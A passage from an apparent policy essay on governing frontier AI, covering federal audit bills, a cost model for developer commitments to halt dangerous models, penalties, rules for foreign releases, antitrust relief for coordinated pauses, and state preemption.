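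A judge also needs money and staff. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and later split it into several bills. The draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, in charge of supervising AI audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the centre's director would license and oversee the independent verifiers. A document from Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the centre, up from $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. But the director would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, whose letter took Fable offline in June. People who mainly fear the government would want a judge whom the secretary could not choose alone.

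Paying for protections early makes a later halt cheaper. Suppose the developer in the model spends 10 at the start on security and on helping customers prepare to switch suppliers, and this cuts the later cost of stopping from 100 to 40. Its expected cost is now 10 + (10% × 40) = 14, which is less than the benefit of 20, so it still signs. But the penalty for breaking its promise to stop now only has to exceed 40, instead of 100, for the developer to keep it. The agreement would have to require the early spending, because the developer's expected cost without it is only 10, so it would not choose to spend the money itself.

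Penalties should grow with what the developer would gain by continuing. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover grows with the company, but a company that expects a halt to cost a tenth of its turnover would rather pay the fine. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is therefore more useful. The agreement can also spread the benefit of signing over time. If antitrust protection is worth 20 a year to a developer that expects six more years of it, losing the protection costs 120, ignoring interest, which is more than the 100 it would cost to stop. The threat of losing protection fails if the new ability makes the developer so powerful that it no longer needs it.

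An agreement also needs a rule for releases by outsiders. Suppose a foreign company publishes a model that a signatory would have had to withhold. Keeping the promise is as much of a sacrifice for the signatory as before, but it now protects other people less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's escape clauses dealt with this situation, but each company judged for itself whether its clause applied. A shared rule could require the appointed judge to confirm that the foreign model is comparable to the withheld one. Signatories could then match the foreign model but not exceed it, which would stop them from pushing the baseline higher among themselves. The same finding could trigger emergency funding for defence, since the people who need protection now have less time to prepare.

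### Which proposals fit together

Some of the proposals supply what others lack. A delayed release gives defenders time to repair critical systems, and public money can fund the repairs. The release date could then depend partly on how many systems they had repaired, with an outside verifier checking the count. A court could also review an emergency halt order faster if independent verifiers had already tested the model. If chips could issue reliable records of the computation they perform, the European Commission would no longer have to rely on developers' own estimates of training compute.

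Antitrust relief might make the if-then pause workable. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise partly because stopping alone seemed futile, and Lawfare lists agreements to pause when a model breaches a safety threshold among the kinds of cooperation developers might attempt. If every leading developer stopped together, none would fall behind another signatory. The relief would have to cover only temporary pauses triggered by an outside judge. Otherwise, companies could use it to restrict supply whenever that suited them. Smaller developers would need to take part too, and Just Security notes that startups have even less money for legal reviews before they cooperate.

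But when combined with licences, the same relief becomes the "moat-digging" that Andrew Ferguson warned of, so a government that grants one should be especially reluctant to grant the other. Jayapal's limits on cross-ownership and shared directors would only reduce the danger, since companies can coordinate without owning each other.

Jayapal's charter would also conflict with scheduled open releases if its emergency shutdown had to work on downloaded copies. Congress would have to limit the shutdown to systems that companies run themselves, or exempt models that have passed the test for release.

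Obernolte and Trahan's June draft combined verifiers with a sunset clause. According to Saxena, it would override state laws on how developers build AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The override would then lapse unless Congress renewed it, so developers who wanted a single national rule would have a reason to make the federal audits work well enough to win renewal. But states might have no system of their own ready to restore, because an override that began in 2027 could stop California's verifiers and Illinois's audits before they started. Trahan's November outline would avoid this by letting stronger state rules stand, but developers would then lose the single national rule that gave them a reason to accept the audits.

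A chip lock would also stop the large models that defenders use, so defenders would need capable open-weight models that run on small computers the lock doesn't cover. The people planning a halt would then have a reason to want some open models released before the halt began.
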